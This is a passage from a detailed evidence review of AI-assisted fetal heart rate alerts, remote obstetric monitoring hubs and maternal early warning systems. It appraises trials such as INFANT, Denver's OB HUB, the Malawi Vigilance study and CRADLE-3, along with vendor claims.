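Other results are evidence against a large spillover. Yellow alerts recurred more often in the comparison group, so staff did not do everything there that they did when they could see alerts. Experts who reviewed the worst outcomes found that poor care had probably affected the result in 38% of cases, about the same share as in earlier research. That share might have fallen if staff had learned a great deal from the software. Some spillover remains possible, and a trial that randomised whole hospitals would largely avoid it.

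Staff may already have known what the alerts showed. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the software in all three trials relied on features that developers had chosen in advance, generally to reproduce the guidelines clinicians already follow. They conclude that useful software would have to find features that are not obvious to people. The timing of red alerts in INFANT fits this explanation. The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups, although staff could see the alert in only one of them. Either staff had already noticed the problem, or seeing the alert did not lead them to deliver the baby sooner. Not every red alert was a reason to deliver, since many came from the mother's pulse.

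A related explanation is that staff saw the problem but responded badly. In INFANT, a panel of an obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife reviewed 71 babies who had both a bad outcome and metabolic acidosis. They found that poor care had probably affected the outcome for 14 of 35 babies in the alert group and 13 of 36 in the comparison group. Most of these failures seemed to be wrong decisions made after someone had recognised the abnormal tracing. Brocklehurst and colleagues therefore abandoned their starting hypothesis that substandard care results largely from failing to recognise abnormal patterns.

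The panel's findings are useful but uncertain. It reviewed so few babies that the findings are consistent with poor care being anywhere from about 19 percentage points less common to 26 points more common in the alert group. Under the trial's protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the notes that the panel read still contained references to each woman's group, which could have influenced its judgements. The review also could not include any baby whom an alert had saved from a bad outcome. But if alerts had saved many babies, the alert group should have had noticeably fewer cases to review, and the numbers were almost equal.

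The software also performed poorly in the same 71 cases. Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018), in *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, judged its reading completely valid in only 24 cases and scored it 6 or less out of 10 in 28. The software had missed decelerations in 15 cases, reduced variability in seven and too-frequent contractions in five. Steer and colleagues counted substandard care in 45 cases, more than the earlier 27, presumably because they included lapses that had not changed the outcome.

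Experts could see the patterns on the same tracings, so these misses were faults in the software rather than limits of the heart rate as a signal. A better program could have flagged the patterns, but saving the babies would also have depended on how staff responded.

In *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, a commentary on the trial, Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017) blame the signal, arguing that current monitors record the fetal ECG too coarsely and discard useful information. They also want to record the baby's brain waves, which in their animal experiments changed as the blood became acidic. Frasch holds a patent on a monitor of this kind. The idea is reasonable, but the US trials of ECG analysis and of the fetal oxygen sensor show that measuring the baby's condition more directly does not guarantee healthier babies.

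The last explanation is that INFANT's main measure was too broad. Of the 343 babies with a poor outcome, 291 (85%) counted only because of a stay in a neonatal unit. If many of those stays had causes that no alert could affect, they would hide a benefit to the other babies. The investigators noticed this problem early in the trial and narrowed the definition. Neonatologists who did not know which group a baby was in then checked each admission for signs of oxygen shortage. When the investigators counted only babies with very severe compromise at birth, the risk ratio was still close to 1, at 0.97 (0.58 to 1.63).

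There were 25 deaths or babies treated with cooling in the group with alerts and 27 in the group without. This does not suggest a benefit, but it is compatible with anything from 46% fewer cases to 60% more. So the objection is partly right. In INFANT, the software did not noticeably reduce the broad group of poor outcomes, but the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on the rarest and worst ones. A trial would need about 380,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in deaths and cooling.

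The best-supported explanations are therefore that the software missed abnormal patterns in many of the worst cases and that staff often made poor decisions about patterns they had recognised. Spillover between the groups could have hidden a modest benefit, but the data provide little evidence that it hid a large one.

### Newer software and remote hubs

O'Sullivan and colleagues noted in 2021 that INFANT was already more than 20 years old. How far its result applies to a current product depends on what has changed. PeriGen's Vigilance may find decelerations more accurately, but it still bases its alerts on the features clinicians look for, so the alerts could likewise repeat what staff already know. Devoe notes that Vigilance has never had a large randomised trial. (He says the same of Omniview-SisPorto, but overlooks the British trial of that system.) Until Vigilance has such a trial, INFANT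 is the closest evidence available, and it gives no reason to expect fewer injured babies.

The result applies less well to models trained on birth outcomes, which might detect danger that staff cannot see. But their encouraging results so far come from stored recordings, where no woman could be treated in response to an alert. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues cited studies of stored tracings in which alerts from the earlier Omniview-SisPorto software were highly predictive of severe acidaemia, yet their trial found no clear benefit.

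The women also differed, because British units used continuous CTG mainly for those at higher risk. In the United States, where nearly all women have it, a smaller share of alerts would be true, and any benefit per thousand labours would probably be smaller. American obstetricians also rarely test blood from the baby's scalp, a test that British staff could use to check a worrying tracing before operating. False alarms might therefore lead to more caesareans in the United States than in INFANT.

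Remote hubs can add a nurse whose job is to check alerts and make sure that someone has a plan, which the trials did not test. In INFANT, alerts appeared on a screen and nobody had that specific job. A hub nurse might recognise that a red alert came from the mother's pulse and ask the bedside nurse to check the sensor. She might also phone when a tracing stayed abnormal for an hour without a decision. If poor responses explain much of INFANT's result, this role is the most promising part of a hub. But the hub nurse may not look at a tracing in time if the software misses its decelerations. She also cannot make the decision to deliver, where much of the preventable harm in INFANT seems to have arisen.

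NIHR Evidence, a service of the public body that funded INFANT, advised maternity units "at this time" to look for other ways of improving recognition and decisions instead of investing in software that reads only the heart rate. No randomised trial of CTG alerts in labour appears to have since reported results that would overturn this advice.

Two registered trials might add to the evidence. *FRI a Method of Reading Cardiotocography (CTG) in Labor* (2024) describes a plan to randomise women with worrying tracings to assessment with the Fetal Reserve Index or to usual care. This would test whether adding the index's other risk factors to the tracing helps, although the stated aim is to identify babies who need urgent delivery, not to show that fewer come to harm. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, lists a single-centre trial comparing computerised with visual reading of CTGs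 to see whether computerised reading leads to more obstetric intervention. Neither trial is likely to be large enough to measure an effect on brain injury or death, and no registered trial appears to randomise women or hospitals to a remote hub.

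## Remote hubs and before-and-after studies

Without a randomised trial of remote hubs, hospitals have to rely mostly on before-and-after studies. The results of these studies also reflect other changes over the same period, such as new staff, new training or a different mix of women. Because serious harm is rare, the outcomes of a few babies can make a system look excellent or useless.

Five studies report enough to examine in detail. Only two involved AI alerts, and only the Denver study combined the alerts with nurses in a hub.

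| Where | Births | AI alerts | Who watched the tracings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, two hospitals | 4,989 | Yes | Hub nurses |
| Ochsner Health, New Orleans, five hospitals | 19,392 | None described | Remote staff |
| Miyazaki, Japan, nine hospitals | 9,139 | No | Specialists at the two larger hospitals |
| Allentown, Pennsylvania, one hospital | 1,622 | No | Staff using central screens |
| Lilongwe, Malawi, one hospital | 7,926 | Yes | Ward staff |

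### Denver's OB HUB

OB HUB is the closest published test of what Lee Health now does. The Denver team compared 2,582 births during the six-month trial with 2,407 in the six months before, all at 37 weeks of pregnancy or later.

| Outcome | Before | During | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby cooled for suspected brain injury | 6 (0.25%) | 2 (0.08%) | 0.13 |
| Cord-blood pH below 7.00 | 4 (0.17%) | 3 (0.12%) | 0.64 |
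| Cord-blood pH 7.00 to 7.09 | 29 (1.20%) | 45 (1.74%) | 0.12 |
| Apgar score below 7 at five minutes | 31 (1.3%) | 27 (1.0%) | 0.43 |
| Emergency or urgent caesarean | 152 (6.3%) | 169 (6.5%) | 0.74 |
| Any caesarean | 671 (27.9%) | 752 (29.1%) | 0.33 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The Denver team called the fall in cooling a favourable trend, but if a coin toss had assigned each of the eight cooled babies to one period or the other, a split at least this favourable to the hub would occur about one time in seven. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall in cooling of more than 90% to a rise of about 50%.

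Cases of milder acidaemia rose by 16. Earlier help through the hub can't explain the whole rise by making severe cases mild, because severe cases fell by only one. The rise may well be due to chance, but if the fall in cooling counts in the hub's favour, this rise should count against it.

Staffing also changed, as a new class of resident physicians started and many nurses left during the pandemic. The results include births on the roughly 10% of shifts when the hub had no nurse, which would make any real benefit look smaller. Without a comparison hospital, nobody can separate these effects from the hub's.

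Staff disagreed about whether the hub had helped. In a survey at the end of the trial, 52 of the 66 nurses who replied (78.8%) thought it had improved safety at least somewhat, compared with 15 of 49 physicians and midwives (30.6%). Among the nurses, 45.5% saw some improvement and 33.3% saw a definite one. The published text gives the correct total for nurses but mistakenly breaks it down as 50.8% and 20.3%, which are the figures from a survey halfway through the trial.

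The nurses' approval is also limited evidence. Their average rating of their ward's safety, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 82.5 before the trial and 82.9 after it. The physicians' and midwives' average fell from 88.8 to 82.6, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Only 33 of about 100 nurses answered the first survey, the team did not match earlier and later replies, and some of those who praised the hub may have worked in it.

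### How many births a clear answer needs

The Denver team acknowledged that its trial was too small. Suppose that hospitals cool 0.25% of babies, as Denver did before the hub, and that a hub really halves this to 0.125%. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% significance level, can estimate the number of births needed in each group with a standard formula:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

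Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula requires about 18,800 births before the hub and another 18,800 after it. Denver had between a seventh and an eighth of that. If a hub halved the rate of cooling, a trial of Denver's size would give a significant result only about one time in six.

Halving is also an ambitious target. Smaller benefits would still matter to families, but they take far longer to detect. The table shows how many years of births each system would need before and after the change.

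| True fall in cooling | Births in each group | Denver's two hospitals (5,000 term births a year) | Maryland's hub (10,000 births a year) | New York's public hospitals (15,000 births a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 18,800 | 3.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| A third | 47,000 | 9.4 years | 4.7 years | 3.1 years |
| A quarter | 87,700 | 17.5 years | 8.8 years | 5.8 years |

Running a before-and-after study for longer adds births and makes the estimate more precise, but it also allows more time for changes unrelated to the hub to affect the results. Over four years before and four years after a hub opens, a hospital will replace much of its staff and revise its guidelines, and its doctors may change their minds about which babies to cool. Adding hospitals is better than adding years, especially if some of them have no hub and can show what would have happened without one.

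After the trial, Denver's health system approved the hub for six more hospitals with about 12,000 women a year, enough to reach 18,800 births in roughly 19 months. No results from the expanded hub appear to have been published.

### Remote watching without AI

The largest hub study comes from Ochsner Health. Martin, Price-Haywood and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Term Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Admissions*, compared births at five hospitals before and after each joined a central monitoring service. They excluded babies who were premature, weighed under 2,500 grams, had major abnormalities or were already expected to need intensive care. These exclusions make an admission a better sign of trouble in labour.

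After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, the odds of an unexpected admission were 8% lower with remote monitoring, which was not a significant reduction (odds ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.06). The unadjusted reduction was 14% and significant (0.86, 0.75 to 0.99), so part of the apparent benefit seems to have come from changes in who was giving birth. The hub may still have prevented some admissions, but Martin and colleagues go a little further than their adjusted result supports when they conclude that it may do so "in some practice settings".

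After adjustment, the odds of a caesarean were still 8% lower (odds ratio 0.92, 0.85 to 0.98), which would reduce a 30% caesarean rate to about 28%. At the busiest hospital, which had the highest-risk women, the odds of a birth with forceps or a suction cup fell by about half. A hub might lower these rates if an experienced nurse reassures a worried colleague that a Category II tracing can wait. But many American hospitals have been trying to reduce caesareans for other reasons, and in a before-and-after study, any reduction from those efforts would look like an effect of the hub.

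*The Regional Centralization of Electronic Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* covers a Japanese district with two larger hospitals and seven small ones. From June 2012, specialists and trained midwives at the larger hospitals could see the small hospitals' tracings day and night. In the 17 months before, 14 of 4,251 babies in the district had a cord-blood pH below 7.10. In the 19 months after, 14 of 4,888 did, which is no real change in the rate.

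Acidaemia fell significantly at the four small hospitals that stayed connected for more than 95% of labours, from 10 of 2,327 babies (0.43%) to 3 of 2,748 (0.11%; p = 0.028). The researchers then excluded cases that better monitoring probably could not have prevented, such as a baby whose umbilical cord had slipped out first, and cases with no usable record. That left six cases before and one after, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

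Two other results from the district make it risky to assume that other hospitals would see the same benefits. The number of babies with acidaemia at the two larger hospitals rose from 3 to 7. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the specialists there were now watching other hospitals' tracings as well as their own, and the researchers called for a study of how extra screens affect accuracy. Caesareans also rose from 19.8% to 25.5% at the three small hospitals that hardly used the network. The network is very unlikely to have caused that rise, so a hospital's figures can change this much within three years for unrelated reasons.

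The study's record of phone calls may be more useful than its outcomes. Over eight months, the specialists reviewed 773 monitoring sessions and raised concerns about 28. Most often, the local obstetrician had mistaken late decelerations for variable ones or had not noticed them. The specialists advised a caesarean in 11 cases, a quick vaginal delivery in 10 and continued watching in 6, and sent a doctor in the remaining case. Only one of the 28 babies had acidaemia.

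So these specialists usually recommended delivery when they called, whereas the nurses at Maryland's NEST make no recommendations. If the Japanese network did prevent acidaemia, this advice could have been the reason, and a hub that only asks about the physician's plan might not have the same effect.

An older study, *Does centralized monitoring affect perinatal outcome?* (Weiss, Balducci and colleagues, 1997), found more caesareans with central monitoring but no significant difference in Apgar scores, cord-blood pH, deaths or intensive care admissions. Lehigh Valley Hospital in Allentown used central screens for 14 weeks in 1994 and 1995 and then went without them for 14 weeks. Caesareans made up 23.6% of the 805 births with the screens and 18.1% of the 817 without them.

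The published percentages imply 190 caesareans with the screens, 34 of them for a worrying tracing, and 148 without, 18 of them for a worrying tracing. Worrying tracings therefore account for only 16 of the 42 extra operations. Staff gave other reasons for the remaining 26, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways unrelated to the screens. The screens were also inside one hospital, with nobody off site to question a reading. The study is a warning that more monitoring can lead to more surgery, but it doesn't contradict Ochsner's result.

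### Malawi and the 82% claim

The most dramatic figures come from Area 25, a public hospital in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, that began using Vigilance during the pandemic. In *Can artificial intelligence-augmented fetal monitoring prevent intrapartum stillbirth and neonatal death*, Chiweza, Iwuh and colleagues (2022) compared the six months before the hospital began using it with the six months after.

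| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 3,843 | 4,083 |
| Stillbirths during labour | 15 (0.39%) | 1 (0.02%) |
| Early newborn deaths | 29 (0.75%) | 7 (0.17%) |
| Both combined | 44 (1.14%) | 8 (0.20%) |
| Caesareans | 403 (10.5%) | 514 (12.6%) |

A drop from 44 deaths to 8 is a reduction of 82%, the figure PeriGen publicises. *AI used to reduce intrapartum stillbirths and early neonatal deaths in Malawi*, from Baylor College of Medicine, the American medical school that helped run the project, puts the reduction at about 75% and does not explain the difference. On either figure, the fall is much too large to be chance, but it is hard to tell what caused it.

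Along with the software, staff received training in using the monitors and recognising abnormal heart rates, and a written scheme for passing alerts to senior physicians. Obstetricians were available 24 hours a day to interpret the results. Chiweza and colleagues do not report whether this cover was new. If it was, it could explain a good part of the improvement. Otherwise, the alerts were used in conditions that the researchers acknowledge are uncommon in the region.

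The monitors may have mattered more than the AI. In hospitals like this one, a midwife often has too many women to listen to each baby's heart as often as she should, so any continuous recording is a big change. Hiroshima University reports that a mobile CTG device used at four health facilities in Tanzania detected abnormal fetal heart rates 8 to 10 times as often and more than halved the risk of stillbirth and newborn death. The Malawi study had no group that used the monitors without the alerts, so it cannot show what the alerts added.

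The size of the fall in deaths is also hard to explain by the alerts alone, because only four of the nine labour rooms had them, along with two antenatal rooms. At the earlier death rate, there would have been about 47 deaths among the 4,083 births. If those had been spread evenly over the nine labour rooms, about 26 would have occurred in the five rooms without alerts, but the whole hospital had only 8. Staff may have put the women at highest risk in the rooms with alerts. Otherwise, something must have made the rooms without alerts safer too.

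The number of caesareans raises a similar doubt. At the earlier rate, the hospital would have performed about 428, so it performed 86 more than expected and had 39 fewer deaths. Saving one life for roughly every two extra operations would be extraordinary. In the trials that compared CTG with intermittent listening, caesareans rose by 63% with no clear fall in deaths. Some babies in Lilongwe may have benefited from getting a caesarean sooner than they otherwise would have, but it seems unlikely that better timing accounts for all 39 fewer deaths.

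Most of the deaths the system may have prevented would have been among babies born alive. Prematurity and infection cause many such deaths, and an alert about the fetal heart rate during labour can do little about either. Chiweza and colleagues do not report the causes of death or whether they followed babies who moved to another hospital.

The new monitors may also have changed whether some stillbirths were classed as deaths before or during labour. A midwife with a new monitor is more likely to discover on the woman's arrival that the baby has already died. She would then record a death before labour that might previously have been recorded as a death during labour. Totals for all stillbirths would settle this, but the published results include only those during labour.

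The two six-month periods also fall in different seasons, and malaria, which can cause stillbirth and premature birth, is worse in Malawi's rainy months. It seems less likely that Area 25 adopted the system after an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway, which is another common concern with such studies. Baylor's Jeffrey Wilkinson says 2% to 6% of babies in Malawi die around delivery, and Area 25's rate was already below that range.

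PeriGen supplied the software and technical support free but gave no direct funding, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest. They named selection and staff expectations as possible sources of bias, called the data preliminary and asked for a trial against ordinary CTG or intermittent listening. One of them, Michael Belfort, who also led the large US trial of fetal ECG analysis, credits the AI "along with enhanced quality of care", a qualification that later publicity tends to omit.

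*A multi-faceted hospital-based intervention for intrapartum care in sub-Saharan Africa*, a randomised trial published in August 2026, gives some idea of what better care can do without AI alerts. It tested a programme called ALERT, which involved no software alerts despite its name, at 16 hospitals in Benin, Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda. The programme combined training, quality improvement, mentoring for managers and changes that staff helped to design. The hospitals adopted it in stages, so researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting.

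Among 134,630 women, the programme reduced the odds of a baby dying shortly before birth or in the first 24 hours by 22% (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94). Stillbirths alone did not clearly fall (0.88, 0.68 to 1.13). If training and closer supervision worked equally well in Lilongwe, they would account for about 10 of the 39 fewer deaths. The other 29 could reflect the monitors, the alerts, the obstetricians or the biases above, but these data cannot show how much each contributed.

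The hospital should have more data by now, which would help. It expected about 8,000 births in 2022, so it has probably handled 30,000 or more since the results came out, but no later figures appear to have been published. *AI in the Labour Ward* (Ajayi and Nwankwo, 2026), which draws lessons from Malawi for Nigeria, still cites the 82% from the first six months. It advises Nigeria to begin with pilots in busy hospitals and to expand only on evidence. That is the right way to use the result, which justifies a proper trial but is weak evidence for the alerts themselves.

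### Changing the response instead of the alert

Shields and colleagues studied six American hospitals that adopted a standard plan for Category II tracings with recurrent significant decelerations. The study is a useful comparison because it tests what staff do after they recognise a pattern, and much of the poor care in INFANT seems to have arisen at that stage.

*A Standardized Approach for Category II Fetal Heart Rate with Significant Decelerations* (2018) compares the 11 months after the hospitals adopted the plan with the six months before. Of 8,515 eligible deliveries, staff screened 3,799 and found 361 women whose tracings met the criteria. Staff followed the plan in 97.8% of these cases, and it recommended delivery in 68%. Low Apgar scores and severe unexpected complications in newborns each became about a quarter less common.

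The rate of first caesareans fell from 19.8% to 18.3%, which is surprising because the plan often called for delivery. Perhaps a clear rule for when to act also gave staff the confidence not to intervene with other women.

There are reasons to doubt that the plan caused all these improvements. Staff never screened more than half of the eligible women, and the plan directly affected only 361 women, about 4% of the total. At the usual rates of low Apgar scores, the reported fall would mean roughly 20 to 40 fewer babies with low scores if it applied to all 8,515 deliveries. The plan could have prevented that many cases among the 361 women, who were at high risk, but that would be a large effect for such a small group. The hospitals may also have become more careful in general.

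Still, this is better evidence of benefit than Denver's. The newborn results were statistically significant, and the study covered 8,515 eligible deliveries after the change, compared with 2,582 births during Denver's trial. A hospital could adopt such a plan without buying anything. It could also combine the plan with a hub, which would give the hub's nurses an agreed standard to cite when they phone bedside staff. No study appears to have compared the plan with and without a hub.

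### What newer services have published

Vendors and hospitals have made larger claims with weaker evidence. CareNX, a company in Pune, India, makes a portable CTG device with software that helps general physicians read the results. According to Hindustan Times' *Startup Mantra*, the company has screened more than a million pregnancies, and admissions to neonatal intensive care have fallen by more than 30% where its product is used. The article does not name a study, a comparison group or a time period.

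A fall of that size can appear without any baby benefiting. Suppose a hospital delivers 1,000 high-risk women a year and 15% of their babies go to intensive care. If the new device also attracts 1,000 low-risk women, whose babies have a 5% admission rate, the overall rate drops from 15% to 10%, a fall of a third, although no woman's risk has changed. Admissions would also fall if screening led doctors to send more high-risk women elsewhere. At Ochsner, adjusting for such differences removed nearly half of a 14% reduction, so an unadjusted 30% from a company's profile deserves very little weight. Even a real fall might be weak evidence about AI, because CareNX's early software relied on decision trees and the company describes machine-learning models trained on large datasets as its next step.

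In California, Hoag hospital started using Vigilance in July 2024 after donors gave nearly $300,000. Szabo (2025) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* the following April that the hospital's caesarean rate had fallen from almost 29% to between 24% and 25%. There was no comparison hospital, and the caesarean rate alone does not show how the babies fared. Caesareans rose significantly in Malawi and changed little in Denver with the same software. Local practice probably explains more of these differences than the alerts do.

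In one of the larger purchases, New York's public hospital system announced in March that it would spend $2.75 million to install Vigilance at its 11 hospitals, which together deliver about 15,000 babies a year (NYC Health + Hospitals, 2026). North Central Bronx went first, and the rest were due to follow by the end of the year. The announcement describes alerts to the team caring for the woman, including in triage, recovery and emergency rooms, but doesn't mention remote nurses.

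It offers no results from New York but cites an unnamed American health system where unexpected complications in full-term babies fell by 12% in two years. Without the system's name or the number of births, outsiders can't check that figure. Even if the figure is accurate, severe complications of this kind fell by more than twice as much in the six hospitals that changed their response to worrying tracings. Installing the software at one hospital after another lets New York compare hospitals that have it with those still waiting, if somebody collects the data.

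Lee Health's hub in Florida has been open for just over a year. The health system has published its study of the contraction alert, but apparently no outcomes for the hub. Becker's Hospital Review reported at the launch that the alerts allow earlier treatment, but this was the aim rather than a measured result. The hub covers about 8,300 births a year, so it has covered around 10,000 so far, too few to show whether it has halved the number of babies who need cooling.

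A before-and-after study of Maryland's NEST hub would be more likely to answer this question. The Daily Record reports that NEST started at three hospitals in May 2024, reached all seven by July and monitors more than 10,000 births a year. Cristina Haas told TechTarget that the hub had sped up some deliveries and that hospital managers had sent grateful emails, but the health system appears not to have published outcome data yet. By December 2026, NEST had probably covered more than 20,000 births. That is enough to detect whether the rate of cooling had halved, if the hospitals can also count the babies they cooled in the two years before NEST opened.

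## Hospital warning systems for the mother

An early warning about the mother is more likely to lead to useful action than one about the baby, for two reasons. Staff can measure her blood pressure and pulse directly, but they have to infer the baby's oxygen supply from its heart rate. Her main complications also have effective treatments. In the Magpie trial of about 10,000 women with pre-eclampsia, for example, magnesium sulphate reduced the risk of eclampsia (seizures caused by pre-eclampsia) by 58%.

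In rich countries, though, maternal deaths are too rare to be a useful test of whether a system works. Friedman, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Obstetric Early Warning Systems*, put pregnancy-related deaths in the United States at 17.3 per 100,000 deliveries in 2013. A study would need about 277,000 births before a system was introduced, and as many after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, by the formula used above for Denver's hub. Lee Health would need more than 30 years to reach that number in each period. Many of these deaths also happen weeks after the woman has gone home, when a ward alert cannot help.

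Researchers therefore mostly count severe maternal morbidity. If it affects 2% of women, about 17,300 births in each period are enough to detect a one-fifth fall. The usual American definition includes blood transfusions, so haemorrhage dominates the total. The rate can also change simply because doctors become more or less willing to give blood.

### The Maternal Early Warning Trigger tool

*Use of Maternal Early Warning Trigger tool reduces maternal morbidity* (Shields, Wiesner and colleagues, 2016) reports the most encouraging American result. The team tested the tool at 6 of the 29 hospitals in one health system, where it later tried its standard plan for Category II tracings. The tool was triggered when one severely abnormal reading or two milder ones lasted more than 20 minutes, or when a nurse was concerned. Staff then followed recommendations for assessing and treating sepsis, heart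 and lung problems, high blood pressure or haemorrhage.

| | Births before | Births after | Severe maternal morbidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pilot hospitals | 24,221 | 12,611 | Fell from 2.0% to 1.6% |
| Other hospitals in the system | 95,718 | 50,641 | No change |

The comparison hospitals make this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study alone, because a trend across the health system would have appeared in both groups. But the system did not assign hospitals at random, and staff at the pilot sites may have been more motivated to improve. A significant fall in one group but not the other is also weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. Admissions to intensive care did not change at the pilot hospitals.

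Friedman and colleagues report that the tool triggered for 2.3% of women, or about 290 of the 12,611. The fall in morbidity means that about 50 fewer women had severe complications. If the alerts alone caused that fall, they prevented a severe complication in roughly one in six of the women flagged. That is possible, but staff who had learned the treatment pathways could also have used them for women who never triggered the tool. The study tested the criteria and the pathways together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*, which ran several scores on past patients' records, could not separate the two effects either.

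An electronic version of the tool had less success. *Implementation and Evaluation of an Electronic Maternal Early Warning Trigger Tool* compared three linked hospitals in the year before and the year after they introduced it. Severe morbidity rose from 1.6 to 2.06 per 100 deliveries (rate ratio 1.28, p = 0.018). The researchers suspect that the rate was unusually low in the first year. They may be right, but the study had no comparison hospitals to test this, and an unusually high rate in that year could just as easily have made an ineffective system look effective.

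Care got faster. The average time before women with sepsis received appropriate antibiotics fell from 1.87 hours to 0.75, and the share of women with severe complications of high blood pressure who got the right drug within an hour rose from 62% to 83%. One reason faster care did not reduce the total may be that the tool missed most of the haemorrhages.

| Type of severe complication | Share the electronic tool detected |
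|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 82% |
| Heart and lung problems | 74% |
| Sepsis | 69% |
| Haemorrhage | 30% |
| All types | 50% |

High blood pressure is part of the definition of pre-eclampsia, so a blood pressure limit will find most cases. In a haemorrhage, blood pressure falls late, and a fast pulse can have many other causes. Alerts based on vital signs are therefore weakest for haemorrhage, which contributes the most cases to the count.

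The tool's alerts were correct far more often than fetal alerts are. If each trigger was for a different woman, the published rates imply that about 45% of the women it flagged had a severe complication. But some of these women were probably already receiving treatment when the tool triggered, and an alert gives no early warning if staff can already see the haemorrhage.

More sensitive criteria are available. Friedman and colleagues describe a British study of 673 admissions in which a warning chart detected 89% of women with complications but flagged 30% of all the women. A ward using the chart would have about 13 times as many women to assess as one using the trigger tool.

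### Software that reads the mother's monitors

The University of Michigan's AlertWatch:OB collects readings every minute without waiting for a nurse to chart them. *Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* reports that 47.6% of its pages were for high blood pressure and 28.2% for a fast pulse. The hospital does not seem to have published the share of pages that staff found useful. The nearest figure comes from the survey by Klumpner and colleagues, in which 64.5% of staff thought the system as a whole improved safety, though they could think so even if most pages were a nuisance.

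There is better evidence on how well the software detects bleeding. *Use of a Novel Electronic Maternal Surveillance System* (Klumpner, Kountanis and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 7,853 deliveries, 120 of which involved severe haemorrhage, and compared the pages the software sent in the 24 hours after birth with the 2014 maternal criteria. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

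| | AlertWatch:OB pages | 2014 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Severe haemorrhages detected | 73 | 90 |
| Severe haemorrhages missed | 47 | 30 |
| Other women flagged | about 1,350 | about 2,610 |
| Share of flagged women with severe haemorrhage | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Michigan's looser limits roughly halved the false alarms but missed 17 more haemorrhages. The software did find 10 that the 2014 criteria missed. It found six of these through a page about severe anaemia on a blood test, and four through readings that the monitor captured but the nurse did not chart. Automatic collection has an advantage here because a nurse who thinks a low blood pressure reading is an error may repeat the measurement and record only the second one. Together, the two methods still missed 20 of the 120 women.

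This study measured detection in women who had already given birth. It did not test whether paging staff reduced bleeding or led to earlier transfusions.

Stanford's children's hospital built the 2014 criteria into its electronic records in case staff missed an abnormal reading. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* (Padilla, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version produced up to 30 alerts a day, mostly because of faulty readings from women who were moving or pushing. The hospital then required two abnormal signs within 30 minutes. It also dropped urine output, because inconsistent measurements had caused 30% of the remaining alerts. The final system averaged 7.2 alerts a day.

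Nurses had to choose a reply to each alert, and those replies give a rough idea of how often it brought news.

| Nurse's reply | Alerts (of 2,643) |
|---|---|
| The physician already knows | 1,368 (52%) |
| Will notify the physician | 751 (28%) |
| Has treated the woman and is monitoring her | 425 (16%) |
| Is not caring for this woman | 86 (3%) |
| No reply | 13 (under 1%) |

In at least two-thirds of cases, someone was already dealing with the problem. The 751 alerts that nurses said they would pass on are the most likely to have made a difference, but some of those nurses would have phoned anyway. The hospital did not check how many calls followed, and it did not measure the women's outcomes or how quickly they were treated. The system was also not fully automated, because nurses still typed in breathing rate and temperature.

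Continuous wearable sensors could fill the gaps between checks. At Stanford, a woman without an epidural may go four hours between sets of vital signs, and a low-risk woman at Michigan may go eight. But more measurements bring more errors. Ordinary monitors in 34 Michigan rooms recorded about 55 oxygen readings below 95% every day, many of them probably false. A sensor worn all night while a woman sleeps, feeds the baby and walks about could produce many more. The trigger tool's results cannot be carried over to such sensors, because its benefit, if real, came from readings that nurses took at intervals and followed up with treatment.

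### CRADLE-3

*Effect of a novel vital sign device on maternal mortality and morbidity* (Vousden, Lawley and colleagues, 2019) reports CRADLE-3, by far the largest trial of a warning device for mothers. The trial covered 536,223 deliveries in eight countries in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. Maternal deaths were about ten times as common as in the United States, so there were far more to prevent.

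The device measures blood pressure and pulse and shows a green, yellow or red light. It also calculates the shock index, the pulse divided by the systolic blood pressure, which can reveal bleeding that neither number shows alone. A woman with a pulse of 119 and a systolic pressure of 91 is within both limits of the 2014 criteria, but her shock index is 1.31, high enough to trigger a page from Michigan's software in the first hours after birth.

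The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which ten areas covering 286 hospitals and clinics switched to the device in random order, one every two months. The researchers also trained 2,747 health workers, appointed local champions and supported each site at least monthly, and the new devices mostly replaced existing equipment. So the trial tested working equipment, training and support as well as the coloured light.

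| Outcome per 10,000 deliveries | Before | After | Unadjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, eclampsia or emergency hysterectomy | 79.4 | 72.8 | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.97) |
| Eclampsia | 53.1 | 47.7 | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.97) |
| Emergency hysterectomy (removal of the womb) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| Death | 18.2 | 18.9 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The 8% fall in the combined outcome came almost entirely from eclampsia, and deaths did not fall. The trial also does not show that the device caused the 8% fall. In a stepped-wedge trial, most deliveries with the device happen later than most of those without it, so any other change over the 20 months can look like an effect of the device. Adjusting for each area's own trend gave an odds ratio of 1.22 (0.73 to 2.06), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds to a doubling.

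The trial covered half a million deliveries and more than 4,000 serious outcomes, but its result was imprecise because the ten areas differed so much. Before the device arrived, the rate of the combined outcome ranged from 39 per 10,000 deliveries in Lusaka, Zambia, to 328 in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Rates within each area also changed more over time than the researchers had expected.

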